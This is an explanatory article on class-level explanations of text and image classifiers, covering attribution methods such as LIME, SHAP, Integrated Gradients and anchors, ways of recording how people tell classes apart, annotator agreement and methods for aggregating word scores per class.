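# Class-level explanations of classifiers as a test of whether a model decides as people do

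## What a class-level explanation is and what it is meant to test

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail, or "zebra" or "beagle" for a photograph. Most classifiers now learn to do this from labelled examples, without anyone specifying what makes a message spam. A class-level explanation is an attempt to state the features, concepts or rules that a classifier relies on across the inputs it assigns to one class. Researchers can compare this explanation with a record of how people recognise the same class, to check whether the model uses the same evidence as people. In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) write that social scientists who classify texts need such explanations both to make this check and to find bias.

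### One spam filter, explained three ways

Suppose a small spam filter reads a message as a set of words and returns a score between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 counts as spam, and the message "Claim your free prize" scores 0.9. A local explanation covers only that prediction, and might be that "prize" contributed 0.6 to the score and "free" 0.2. A class-level explanation of "spam" covers every message the filter puts in that class, and might list "prize", "winner", "password" and "verify" as the words that lead the filter to classify messages as spam. A description of the whole model would give the weight of every word for both classes and how the weights combine. This would fit on a page for a filter with fifty words, but the full description of a large neural network is a list of parameters that no one can read.

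The literature disagrees on how to categorize class-level explanations. Saynova and colleagues count them among the "global" methods, while Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, call them "semi-local". The choice of inputs matters more. Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025), in *Extending XReason*, explain a network traffic classifier by taking all the training inputs that the model assigns to a class, extracting for each a minimal set of features that accounts for the prediction, and pooling the sets. Saynova and colleagues by default keep only the inputs that the model classifies correctly. This probably makes the model's decisions look slightly more like people's than they are, since the model's version of the class is most likely to differ from the human one on the inputs it misclassifies.

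### The local methods underneath

Many class-level explanations start from local ones, and four local methods come up again and again.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the input. For a text, LIME deletes words at random to make some thousands of copies, runs the classifier on each, and gives more weight to the copies that stay close to the original. It then fits a linear model $g$ to the classifier's scores $f$ by minimising

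$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $z$ is a copy, $z'$ the list of words left in it and $\pi_x(z)$ its closeness to the original message $x$. A cap on the number of words keeps the result short, and the weights of the linear model are the explanation. The method needs nothing but the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier. It can only find what the deletions can show, though: the same paper mentions a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of image patches could explain. Chance also enters through the copies. When Jemaa and colleagues ran LIME twice on the same inputs, the scores and rankings came out different each time.

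Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players whose usefulness depends on who else is playing. In a classifier the features are the players and the score is the payoff. Say the spam filter gives 0.1 with neither "free" nor "prize" in the message, 0.2 with "free" alone, 0.6 with "prize" alone and 0.9 with both. Adding "free" first raises the score by 0.1, and adding it after "prize" raises it by 0.3, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2. For "prize" the two steps are 0.5 and 0.7, which gives 0.6. Together the values make up the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. In general, for a set $F$ of features,

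$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes four scores for two words but more than a billion for thirty, so in practice they are approximated. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the usual approximations, called SHAP, which handle missing features by averaging the model's predictions over their possible values. They also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values with a particular weighting of the altered copies, but not with LIME's own weighting.

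Integrated Gradients needs access to the inside of the model. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one nudges an input slightly, and the obvious idea is to give each word its gradient. The trouble is that scores level off. If a message is already so full of prize talk that a little more or less makes no difference, the gradient is zero, though the prize talk is the whole reason for the label. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up the gradients along a straight line from a blank baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

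$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For pictures, the blank is a black image. For text, it is a row of zeros in place of the numbers that encode the words. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the blank, and 20 to 300 steps along the line are usually enough to calculate them. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that this is the only method that satisfies a few reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. They then offer four sets of axioms of their own.

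Axioms still leave a choice between attribution methods. For example, a model's score might be the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both and an input of $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. Integrated Gradients credits the whole score to $x_1$, the smaller number. Shapley values credit half to each, because changing either one alone from its baseline leaves the score at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Anyone who compares attributions with what people attend to has already made that choice, perhaps without noticing.

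Anchors give a rule, while the other three methods give scores. An anchor is a part of the input that keeps the prediction fixed when everything else changes. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes an anchor for text as a subset of the words. In *Anchors* (2018), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, the words "not" and "bad" anchor a positive label from a film-review classifier. The algorithm keeps these two words, swaps the others for similar ones, and requires the label to stay positive in at least 95% of the resulting texts. It starts with an empty rule, adds one word at a time, and stops when the rule is reliable enough, which favours short rules that apply to many texts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats anchors as a boundary case because they don't give each feature a score. To explain a class with anchors, one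 therefore has to collect and count rules instead of averaging scores.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what drives the model's predictions. Plausibility is how right it looks to people, and an explanation can have either quality without the other.

A second spam filter might be trained on mail in which all the spam came from an old archive that stamped "archived copy" at the foot of each message. The filter would learn to use the stamp to detect spam. An explanation that lists "archived" and "copy" would then be faithful, but it would look absurd to anyone who knows what spam is. Something similar happened when Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME traced a prediction to the words "Posting", "Host"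 and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Such a feature is a spurious cue, meaning that it goes with the label in the data but is not part of what people mean by the class.

Suppose someone explains the archive-stamp filter by listing "prize", "winner" and "free", the most common words in the messages it catches. The list is plausible but wrong as an explanation, because the filter would give the same labels with all three words deleted. It could still mislead a comparison with people, because it would match the human account very well. An explanation that named the archive stamp would seem absurd, but it is the sort of result the comparison is meant to find. A researcher therefore needs separate evidence, from interventions on the model, that an explanation is faithful before drawing any conclusion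 from a match or a mismatch.

### What sort of likeness is at stake

"The model decides as people do" can mean at least three things. Output agreement means that the model and people assign the same labels. Feature agreement means that they use the same evidence, as when both call a message spam because it promises a prize. Process agreement means that they turn the evidence into a decision in the same way. A person and a spam filter can use the same evidence but process it differently. The person might reason that strangers do not give away money and that the sender must want something, while the filter adds up word weights.

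Comparing a model's labels with people's is enough to measure output agreement. A class-level explanation is meant to test feature agreement, which is whether the model and people rely on the same features. It can show that a mail filter gets the right labels by relying on the archive stamp. The labels alone would reveal this only if someone tested the filter on mail without the stamp.

Explanations built from attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed, mostly cannot test process agreement. Sundararajan and colleagues make it an axiom that two networks with the same output on every input must receive the same attributions, however differently they compute it. This makes sense for assigning credit for the output, but it means that Integrated Gradients, by design, cannot distinguish a network that works as people do from one that produces identical outputs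 another way. Neither can LIME, which uses only the outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues note that they have not dealt with interactions between features or with the logic of the network. Anchors go a little further, since a rule can show that "not" and "bad" count jointly, but the rule still doesn't show how the model gets from the words to the label.

### Why the comparison needs the whole class

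People asked what spam is will describe it in general terms, as unwanted messages that try to sell or steal something, rather than describe one particular e-mail. To compare a model with people, we need an equally general explanation of how the model identifies spam. A single local explanation, which covers only one of the model's decisions, is a poor guide to that general pattern.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, measured how poorly an inference from a single explanation can generalise. They took a language model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews and looked at one review in which the word "memorable" had a high SHAP score, 0.48. A natural inference is that the model gives strongly positive words strong positive weight. They tested this across the data as a rule that words more positive than "memorable" score between 0.48 and 1, and it held 3.1% of the time. To make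 it hold about 90% of the time, they had to extend the range down to −0.01, so that the rule meant little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive label. The inference that the model ignores words like "for" did better, but over a third of such words had scores too large to neglect.

People can also draw conclusions too quickly from explanations of images. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin found that the anchor for one photograph of a zebra included neither a head nor four legs, and they contrast this with the patterns people use to detect zebras. They may well be right, but their claim rests on one photograph and their own sense of how people detect zebras. A heat map or an anchor for a single picture could always be an exception.

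Pooling over a class can also hide which features occurred together. The first filter might catch a hundred messages, fifty of them prize frauds that it recognises by "prize" and fifty attempts at password theft that it recognises by "password". If the word it recognises contributes 0.8 in each message, each word averages 0.4 over the class. No message involves both words, but a reader of the averages would suppose that spam typically does, because they would be the same if every message contained both words and each contributed 0.4. Pooling sets of features, as Jemaa and colleagues do, has the same weakness, because the pooled set does not record those combinations.

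The problem is worse if one of the two cues is spurious. If the filter recognises fifty messages in the class by "prize" and the other fifty by the archive stamp, the averaged explanation matches the human account about halfway. This looks like a moderate likeness to people, but the filter uses the human cue on half the messages and does not use it on the rest. One remedy is to group the local explanations before averaging. Wan and colleagues describe one such method, SpRAy, which clusters heat maps by similarity to find the strategies a model uses repeatedly, including spurious ones. On the spam example, it ought to return two clusters of fifty.

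Some authors use "class-level" for an explanation of one image with respect to one class. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls a map for a given photograph class-level if the question is "Why husky?" and group-level if the question is "Why dog?". The term there describes how specific the question is, and the map is still a local explanation. Below, "class-level" always refers to the inputs of a class taken together.

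The check then runs in this order:

1. Record how people tell the classes apart, preferably before anyone has seen the model's explanation, since it is easy to find "prize" obvious after reading it on a list.
2. Extract an explanation for each class from the model, as a word list, a set of image parts or concepts, or written rules.
3. Test whether the explanation is true of the model. If deleting the listed words leaves the labels as they were, go back to step 2.
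4. Measure how far the explanation matches the human account, with the agreement between people themselves as the ceiling.
5. Judge what the match or mismatch shows about the model, given that people may themselves use several cues and that a good match on features leaves the process open.

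## Recording how people tell the classes apart

The account of how people tell the classes apart is written before anyone sees the model's explanation, because people easily find reasons for things they have already seen. Suppose an explanation of "spam" contains the word "Tuesday". If nobody has written down how people recognise spam, someone will soon suggest that fraudsters send their mail early in the week, and the word will be accepted as a human cue. "Friday" could be explained just as easily, by a story about tired office workers. If the account already exists, researchers can check whether it mentions weekdays.

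Experimental evidence gives this worry some support. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) found that people were more likely to agree with a model's label when the explanation fitted their intuitions about the task. They concluded that researchers need to articulate and measure those intuitions. Their participants judged single predictions, but a list for a whole class is at least as open to the same effect.

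### Highlighted words and regions

The simplest method is to have annotators label each input and highlight the words or image regions that led them to that label. Highlights have the same form as attributions, so the two are easy to compare. Pooling the highlights from all the messages that people call spam gives a word list for the class. However, a highlight does not record why a word mattered, or whether two words mattered only in combination.

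Pooling also requires a decision about disputed words. Say three annotators read "Claim your free prize today". Ann marks "free" and "prize", Ben marks "claim", "free" and "prize", and Cem marks only "prize". The union of their marks has three words and the intersection has one. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that a union lets in words of doubtful value, while an intersection drops words that carry partial information about the class. Including the disputed words in training helped the models in its hate-speech experiments, but that doesn't settle which version describes people better. It seems safest to keep every annotator's marks and weight each word by the share of people who chose it, here 1 for "prize", 0.67 for "free" and 0.33 for "claim". Annotators who mark many words, like Ben, will still lengthen the list.

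### Reasons in people's own words

A written reason can express what a highlight can't, such as "strangers don't give away money". Much of the recent work on such reasons concerns natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes VariErrNLI, a dataset for which four annotators labelled about 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, 1,933 in all. In a second round, they judged whether each reason, including their own, plausibly supported its label. This helps separate real differences in interpretation from mistakes, but it requires a second pass through the data and tests only whether a reason is plausible.

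Someone then has to turn the sentences into features. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, tried several methods. The crudest gives an input word a score of 1 if it also occurs in the written reason and 0 if it doesn't, leaving out common words like "the". On the spam example, a reason like "this is a lottery scam" would give "prize" a score of 0. They also had three experts infer which words the writer had in mind, but this was so slow that they did it for only 60 examples. They still preferred written reasons to direct scoring, because most people find it easier to explain a label than to predict which deleted word would change a model's output. The reasons they used came from people who were trying to fool a model, and who explained both why the correct label was right and why the model had missed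 it. An account of how people tell the classes apart would use only the first explanation.

A more basic difficulty is that the reason a person gives for a judgement may not be its cause. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people's behaviour changed but they could not report the change. In one, by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues, participants took a second series of electric shocks. Those given a poor justification for it learned faster and had weaker physiological reactions to the shocks than those given a good one, but did not report significantly less pain. In another, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, participants shifted their opinion after writing an essay against it, then recalled having held the new opinion a week earlier.

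Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for a reason apply a theory about what would plausibly produce such a response, rather than looking up the actual cause. Their report is right when the real cause happens to be salient and plausible. These experiments concern attitudes and motives, so applying the proposal to classification is an extrapolation. If it holds, a reader who calls a message spam because of the word "prize" will probably say so, but a reader put off by odd spacing in the sender's address may also mention "prize". Stated reasons would then be least reliable for cues that nobody expects, which are especially important when comparing people with a model.

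Critics immediately objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's own experiments soon found that participants had some access to what had influenced them. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, still treated Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended verbal reports as data, as typical of polarised opinion on introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection.

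That may well defend introspection, but it is little help here, because to compare features we need to know which parts of a message led a person to call it spam. It is sensible to treat stated reasons as hypotheses and test them on people. If readers say that "prize" is a sign of spam, we can show other readers the same messages without the word and see whether their labels change.

### Lists of typical features

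Researchers can also ask people to list what members of the class are like, without showing them individual inputs. This takes minutes, and the answers already describe the class in general terms, as the comparison requires. The classic study of such lists also shows what can go wrong with them.

*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) took six common categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit, and chose twenty members of each, from typical ones like "chair" to marginal ones like "telephone". Four hundred students each listed attributes for six of these words, with 90 seconds per word. Two judges then removed the obviously false attributes and added each remaining attribute to any other member it was clearly true of. Four of the categories had exactly one attribute shared by all twenty members, and the other two had none. Three of those four attributes, such as "you eat it"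 for fruit, were also true of many things outside the category.

The members of each category were linked by what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance. For example, if three items have the attributes AB, BC and CD, each shares an attribute with its neighbour, but no attribute is common to all three. Rosch and Mervis scored each attribute by the number of members that have it, and each member by the sum of its attributes' scores. In the example, A scores 1, B 2, C 2 and D 1, so AB gets 3, BC 4 and CD 3, and BC should seem the best example of the category. In the real data, the ranking by this score closely matched people's ratings of how typical each member was, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94.

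Participants who heard the result generally insisted that the members must have many attributes in common, even when they could not name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis had a good explanation, which is that people who think of the best examples when they hear a category's name will naturally assume that all its members share the features those examples have in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and zero.

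A short list of features can misdescribe how people recognise a class as badly as it misdescribes how a model does. People asked what spam is like will describe typical spam, perhaps prize frauds, even though they would recognise an attempt to steal passwords just as surely by other signs. A model that uses "prize" on some messages and "password" on others might then seem to decide differently from people when it is doing much the same thing. It is better to collect features from people for many individual messages, including borderline ones, and to record which features occurred together.

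This matters more for some classes than for others. Rosch and Mervis found that narrower categories such as chairs and cars have many more attributes common to all their members, so a short list might be enough for "beagle" even though it fails for "spam". For furniture and fruit, they gave people the names of objects rather than showing them the objects. Lists made this way record what people know about a category, and some of that knowledge, such as that fruit is edible, isn't used directly to recognise a photograph.

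### Codebooks and similarity judgements

A codebook is a set of written definitions that experts draw up for annotators, for example "code as phishing if the message asks for a password". A taxonomy similarly defines kinds of features or reasons. *LiTEx* (2025) provides one for the explanations people give in natural language inference. Both organize the human account and let different annotators use the same categories, but they require expert time and training, and their categories reflect the experts' theories. Michalak and Ackerman (2020), who studied how people picture someone threatening, suggest that the cues researchers expect may differ from those that appear when a method constrains expectations. A study meant to describe ordinary readers therefore needs to check its codebook against them.

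People can judge similarity without naming any features. Rosch and Mervis used similarity judgements too. For each category, fifteen people rated every pair among 21 words (the twenty members and the category name) on a nine-point scale. On a map drawn from the ratings, the most typical members lay nearest the centre. The number of pairs grows from 210 for 21 items to 4,950 for a hundred, and the ratings don't show which features made two items similar. Rosch and Mervis found the dimensions of their maps hard to interpret.

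One way round this is to build the stimuli from known parts. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior in understandable functional features*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) generated random faces from numerical settings for shape and texture. On each of 1,800 trials, a participant picked from six faces the one most like a familiar colleague and rated the likeness on a six-point scale. Because the researchers knew every face's settings, they could work out which settings predicted the ratings. The method takes a lot of work, even for fourteen participants and four colleagues' faces, and it needs a stimulus generator, which few classes have.

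### Reverse correlation

Reverse correlation also does without named features, and its answer comes as a picture of what separates two classes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a neutral stimulus that people assign about equally often to class A and class B.
2. On each trial, add a fresh pattern of random noise to it.
3. Ask which class the result belongs to, and record only the answer.
4. Average the noise from all the "A" trials, average the noise from all the "B" trials, and subtract the second average from the first.

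The result is $c=\bar n_A-\bar n_B$, where $\bar n_A$ and $\bar n_B$ are the two average noise patterns. Psychologists call $c$ a classification image. The noise occasionally makes the stimulus look a little more like one class, and averaging shows what the noise patterns had in common on those occasions.

In a simple example, the neutral stimulus is a strip of three grey pixels, and the noise makes each one brighter (+1) or darker (−1). Without being aware of the rule, a person answers "A" when the left pixel is brighter than the middle one, "B" when it is darker, and guesses when they are equal. The right pixel does not affect the answer.

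| Trial | Left | Middle | Right | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | A |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | A |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | B |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | −1 | B |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | −1 | A (guess) |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | +1 | A (guess) |
| 7 | +1 | +1 | +1 | B (guess) |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | B (guess) |

The noise on the four "A" trials averages (0.5, −0.5, 0) and on the four "B" trials (−0.5, 0.5, 0). The difference, (1, −1, 0), matches the person's rule that a bright left pixel and a dark middle one count towards A and the right pixel has no effect. This worked because the guesses happened to cancel out. If the person had guessed "B" on trial 5 and "A" on trial 7, the right pixel would also have scored 1, and a cue the person ignores would have looked as important as a real one. Real experiments therefore need many trials so that the guesses average out.

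In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) used the method to find out how people tell male faces from female ones. Their neutral stimulus was a face midway between the average male face and the average female face. Sixteen students each spent about an hour judging 1,000 noisy versions of this face, and never saw it without noise.

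The result is a class-level account because it averages over everything the person assigned to each class. People give only labels, not reasons, so the account needs no introspection and Nisbett and Wilson's objection to stated reasons doesn't apply. In *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens*, the researchers even urged participants to go by their gut reactions.

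A classifier also gives labels, so the same four steps work on a model. Song and colleagues showed 20,000 noisy faces to a neural network and did the same subtraction, which put the human and model results in the same units. A second network leaned towards "male" on the noisy faces, so they counted a face as male only when it activated that network's "male" output more than the noisy faces did on average.

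Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images* that the method always yields an image, even from random answers, and that researchers can easily persuade themselves that they see something in it. To guard against this, they simulate 10,000 participants who answer at random and check whether the real image differs from the neutral face by more than the simulated ones do. Each of their own participants did 1,000 trials, in about 34 minutes on average, but only 68% of those in the laboratory and 54% of those online produced an image that passed, so the test could not rule out that the rest were guessing.

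A blank result is also ambiguous. Someone who answers "A" whenever the left and middle pixels match, and "B" otherwise, is consistent, but all the averages in the three-pixel example come out at zero because the subtraction only detects features that matter individually.

The choice of neutral stimulus also limits what can appear in the resulting image. The study of immigrants and citizens started from an average of White men's faces, while *Picture a scientist*, which asked what people think a scientist looks like, started from faces of men and women of four ethnic groups. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, each person needs thousands of trials if the stimulus is pure noise, but only several hundred if the noise is added to a face. The images are blurry either way. *Introducing the brief reverse correlation* (Schmitz,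 Rougier and Yzerbyt, 2024) offers a shorter version because running so many trials is a practical and financial burden. For text, it is hard to see what the neutral stimulus would be, since a message with random words added soon stops reading like a message.

### Disagreement between annotators and the noise ceiling

People will disagree whichever instrument one uses, and a model can't be expected to match them better than they match one another. Agreement among people is therefore called the noise ceiling. For highlights, a common measure is the number of words both people marked divided by the number either marked. In "Claim your free prize today", for example, Ann and Ben share two of the three words they marked between them (0.67), Ann and Cem one of two (0.50), and Ben and Cem one of three (0.33). The noise ceiling is the average, 0.50.

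A model whose explanation scores 0.50 against these three is as close to them as they are to each other. It could score higher with an explanation that falls in the middle of the group. For example, "free" and "prize" would score 1, 0.67 and 0.50, an average of 0.72. No choice of words has a higher average, so a score near 1 is impossible.

The ceiling for a class-level comparison has to come from people's accounts of the whole class. Researchers can divide the annotators at random into two halves, build a scored word list from each, and correlate the lists. The full group's list is steadier than either half's, so the correlation between halves needs correcting. If it is 0.6, the standard correction, $2r/(1+r)$, gives an estimated correlation of 0.75 between the full group's list and that of a second group of the same size. A model that correlates with the full group's list at 0.6 has then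 reached 80% of the ceiling. Using classification images, Brinkman and colleagues came close to measuring such a ceiling directly. The group images from their laboratory and online samples correlated at 0.84 for male faces and 0.87 for female ones.

Published agreement figures need careful interpretation because they depend on what the annotators were shown. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) for the highlights in three datasets: 0.46 for hate speech, 0.64 for grammatical acceptability and 0.84 for the sentiment of film reviews. The paper attributes the differences to how subjective the tasks are, which may partly explain them. But the hate-speech annotators marked the words themselves, while annotators for the other two datasets checked highlights proposed by a language model, and people shown the same suggestion tend to agree.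 *LiTEx* shows a similar contrast. Two annotators who received the same written explanation and marked the words supporting it overlapped at 0.889, but their overlap with the dataset's original highlights was only 0.659 and 0.712. Judging a model against 0.889 would probably be too strict if it never saw the explanation.

People can also agree on a label for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) takes only the items on which two annotators gave the same label and measures how often their reasons fall into the same category, corrected for chance. If the categories match on 60% of those items and would match on 20% by chance, the corrected figure is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.5. Even one person can give the same label twice for different reasons. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), five annotators judged the same statements once against a text and once against a picture.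 The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations and found cases of this. They had picked items on which the pattern of disagreement differed between text and picture, so such cases may be rarer elsewhere.

Some disagreement reflects consistent differences between people rather than noise. Daube and colleagues found such differences, since their best models predicted a participant's ratings better than the other participants' ratings did. Having the same people repeat the task a few days later, as Brinkman and colleagues did, can also reveal them. If people agree with themselves much better than with each other, the average doesn't describe any particular person, and it makes more sense to compare the model with each person, or with groups of people who use the same cues.

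## Building a word list for each class of a text classifier

Highlights from several annotators give a scored word list for a class, such as 1 for "prize" and 0.67 for "free" in the spam example. The simplest way to compare a text classifier with people is to extract a list of the same form from the model. Most methods follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose the texts to explain.
2. Score the words in each text with a local method, such as LIME, Integrated Gradients or anchors.
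3. Aggregate the scores into one number for each word and class.
4. Filter out words that are too rare, too common or too unstable to be informative.
5. Look up the remaining words in the texts they came from.

Each step involves a choice that can make the model look more or less like people.

### Which texts to explain

Suppose a filter puts 100 messages in the spam class. Eighty are spam, and the other 20 are newsletters that it misclassifies because they contain "unsubscribe". Five of the real spam messages also contain the word. If a researcher explains all 100 messages, "unsubscribe" appears in 25% of them and will probably rank high in the word list. If the researcher explains only the 80 correct ones, it appears in about 6% and may drop off the list, while it ranks first if they explain only the errors.

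*Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds the word list from every text that the model assigns to the class, whatever its true label, because the goal is to explain the model. *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022) uses only the correct predictions to reduce noise, and mentions that the incorrect ones could be used for error analysis. For comparing the model with people, using all predictions seems the better default, with a separate list for the errors, where a cue like "unsubscribe" is easiest to see.

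A word list can be built from the training texts or from new ones. Shi and colleagues explain the model's predictions on the training texts, since the model learned from them. A list made this way may include words that the model memorised from a few documents and that will rarely appear in new texts. Held-out texts give a better idea of what the model relies on in use.

### Scoring the words in each text

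A negative LIME or Shapley value means that a word counts against the class. Some methods ignore the sign. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026), for example, takes absolute values to measure a word's influence in either direction. On a list for spam, this would put "meeting" near the top if the word strongly lowered the spam score. Annotators who highlight the evidence for their label would never mark it, so the list would differ from theirs even if they agreed with the model that the word counts against spam. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) keeps only the nonnegative SHAP scores, which suits a comparison with highlights better.

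Scores from different texts may not be on the same scale either. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, point out that the size of a LIME score depends on the number of words in the explanation and on the prediction being explained. The usual remedy is to rescale the scores within each text, for instance by dividing them by their total. Averages will then favour words from short messages, because a word gets 0.5 on average in a two-word message but 0.01 in a hundred-word letter.

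Integrated Gradients has another problem with text, because the points between the blank and the actual word don't correspond to any word. For this reason, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) includes a variant that follows a non-linear path.

### Sums favour common words and averages favour rare ones

Suppose LIME gives "the" a meaningless score of 0.01 in each of 3,000 spam messages, and gives "refund" 0.9 in each of 20. If we rank words by total score, "the" comes first, with 30 against 18 for "refund". Ranking by average score is more sensible, since it puts "refund" above "the". But a surname that occurs only once and happens to score 0.95 would then rank above both.

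Widely used software has the same problem as the sum. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) explain in *Summarize with Caution* that the SHAP package ranks features by their mean absolute score over all inputs. For words, this divides every sum by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. All ten developers they interviewed used such rankings, although some pointed out that the method undervalues features that are rare but have a large influence when present. Seven developers then saw rankings based on four different statistics and became, probably rightly, less certain that they understood the model.

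*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) compares four ways of aggregating anchors. Each anchor is a single word, and a language model supplies replacements for the other words. Let $A^+(w,c)$ be the number of times word $w$ is an anchor in texts that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $A^-(w,c)$ the number of times it occurs in those texts without being an anchor.

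The oldest score comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who take the square root of the sum:

$$G_{\mathrm{sq}}(w,c)=\sqrt{A^+(w,c)}.$$

The square root narrows the gaps between words but leaves them in the same order as the plain sum. Van der Linden and colleagues proposed an average over the word's occurrences, which in terms of anchors is

$$G_{\mathrm{av}}(w,c)=\frac{A^+(w,c)}{A^+(w,c)+A^-(w,c)}.$$

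They also proposed an entropy-weighted score, which lowers the score of words that matter for many classes at once. It first works out how a word's square-root score divides among the classes, $h(w,c)=G_{\mathrm{sq}}(w,c)/\sum_{c'}G_{\mathrm{sq}}(w,c')$. The entropy $H_w=-\sum_c h(w,c)\log h(w,c)$ is zero if the word matters for one class only and highest if it matters equally for all. With $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ as the lowest and highest entropy of any word, the score is

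$$G_{\mathrm{h}}(w,c)=\left(1-\frac{H_w-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)G_{\mathrm{sq}}(w,c).$$

Mor and colleagues' own score rests on a simple model of noise. They assume that the anchor algorithm is right with probability $\alpha$. When it is right, the word comes from a distribution $q$ of genuine anchors. When it is wrong, the word comes from the background distribution $p$, which also produces all the words that are not anchors. A word's share of the observed anchors is then a mixture, $\alpha q+(1-\alpha)p$. Its share of the non-anchors gives an estimate of $p$, and solving for $q$ gives

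$$\tilde q(w,c)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+(w,c)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w',c)}-\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\frac{A^-(w,c)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w',c)}.$$

Some scores can be negative, so they smooth the scores into probabilities, which doesn't change the order of the words. They use $\alpha=0.5$, so the score before smoothing is twice the word's share of the anchors minus its share of the non-anchors.

For example, a class might have 100 anchors and 10,000 non-anchors in total. The word "the" is an anchor 20 times and a non-anchor 2,980 times, "refund" is an anchor in 18 of its 20 occurrences, and a surname occurs once, as an anchor.

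| Word | $A^+$ | $A^-$ | Square-root score | Average score | Probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 20 | 2,980 | 4.47 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| "refund" | 18 | 2 | 4.24 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| a surname | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The square-root score ranks "the" first, the average ranks the surname first, and the probabilistic score ranks "refund" first. The probabilistic score for "the" is 2 × 0.20 − 0.298, or about 0.10, because "the" makes up 20% of the anchors but 29.8% of the non-anchors.

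The result depends partly on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1, the algorithm makes no mistakes, nothing is subtracted, and "the" leads again. "Refund" leads for any value below about 0.93. At 0.2, "the" scores below zero and ranks behind the surname. Researchers who use the score should check that their conclusions hold for several values of $\alpha$.

The entropy-weighted score of "the" depends on how often it is an anchor in other classes. If it is an anchor equally often in spam and in other mail, its entropy is highest and its score falls to zero. Even if it is an anchor 20 times in spam and only 5 times elsewhere, its score falls from 4.47 to 0.37. But if it is an anchor only in spam, it keeps its score of 4.47 and stays in first place. Mor and colleagues found that anchors commonly appear in at most one class, so the weighting made little difference in their data.

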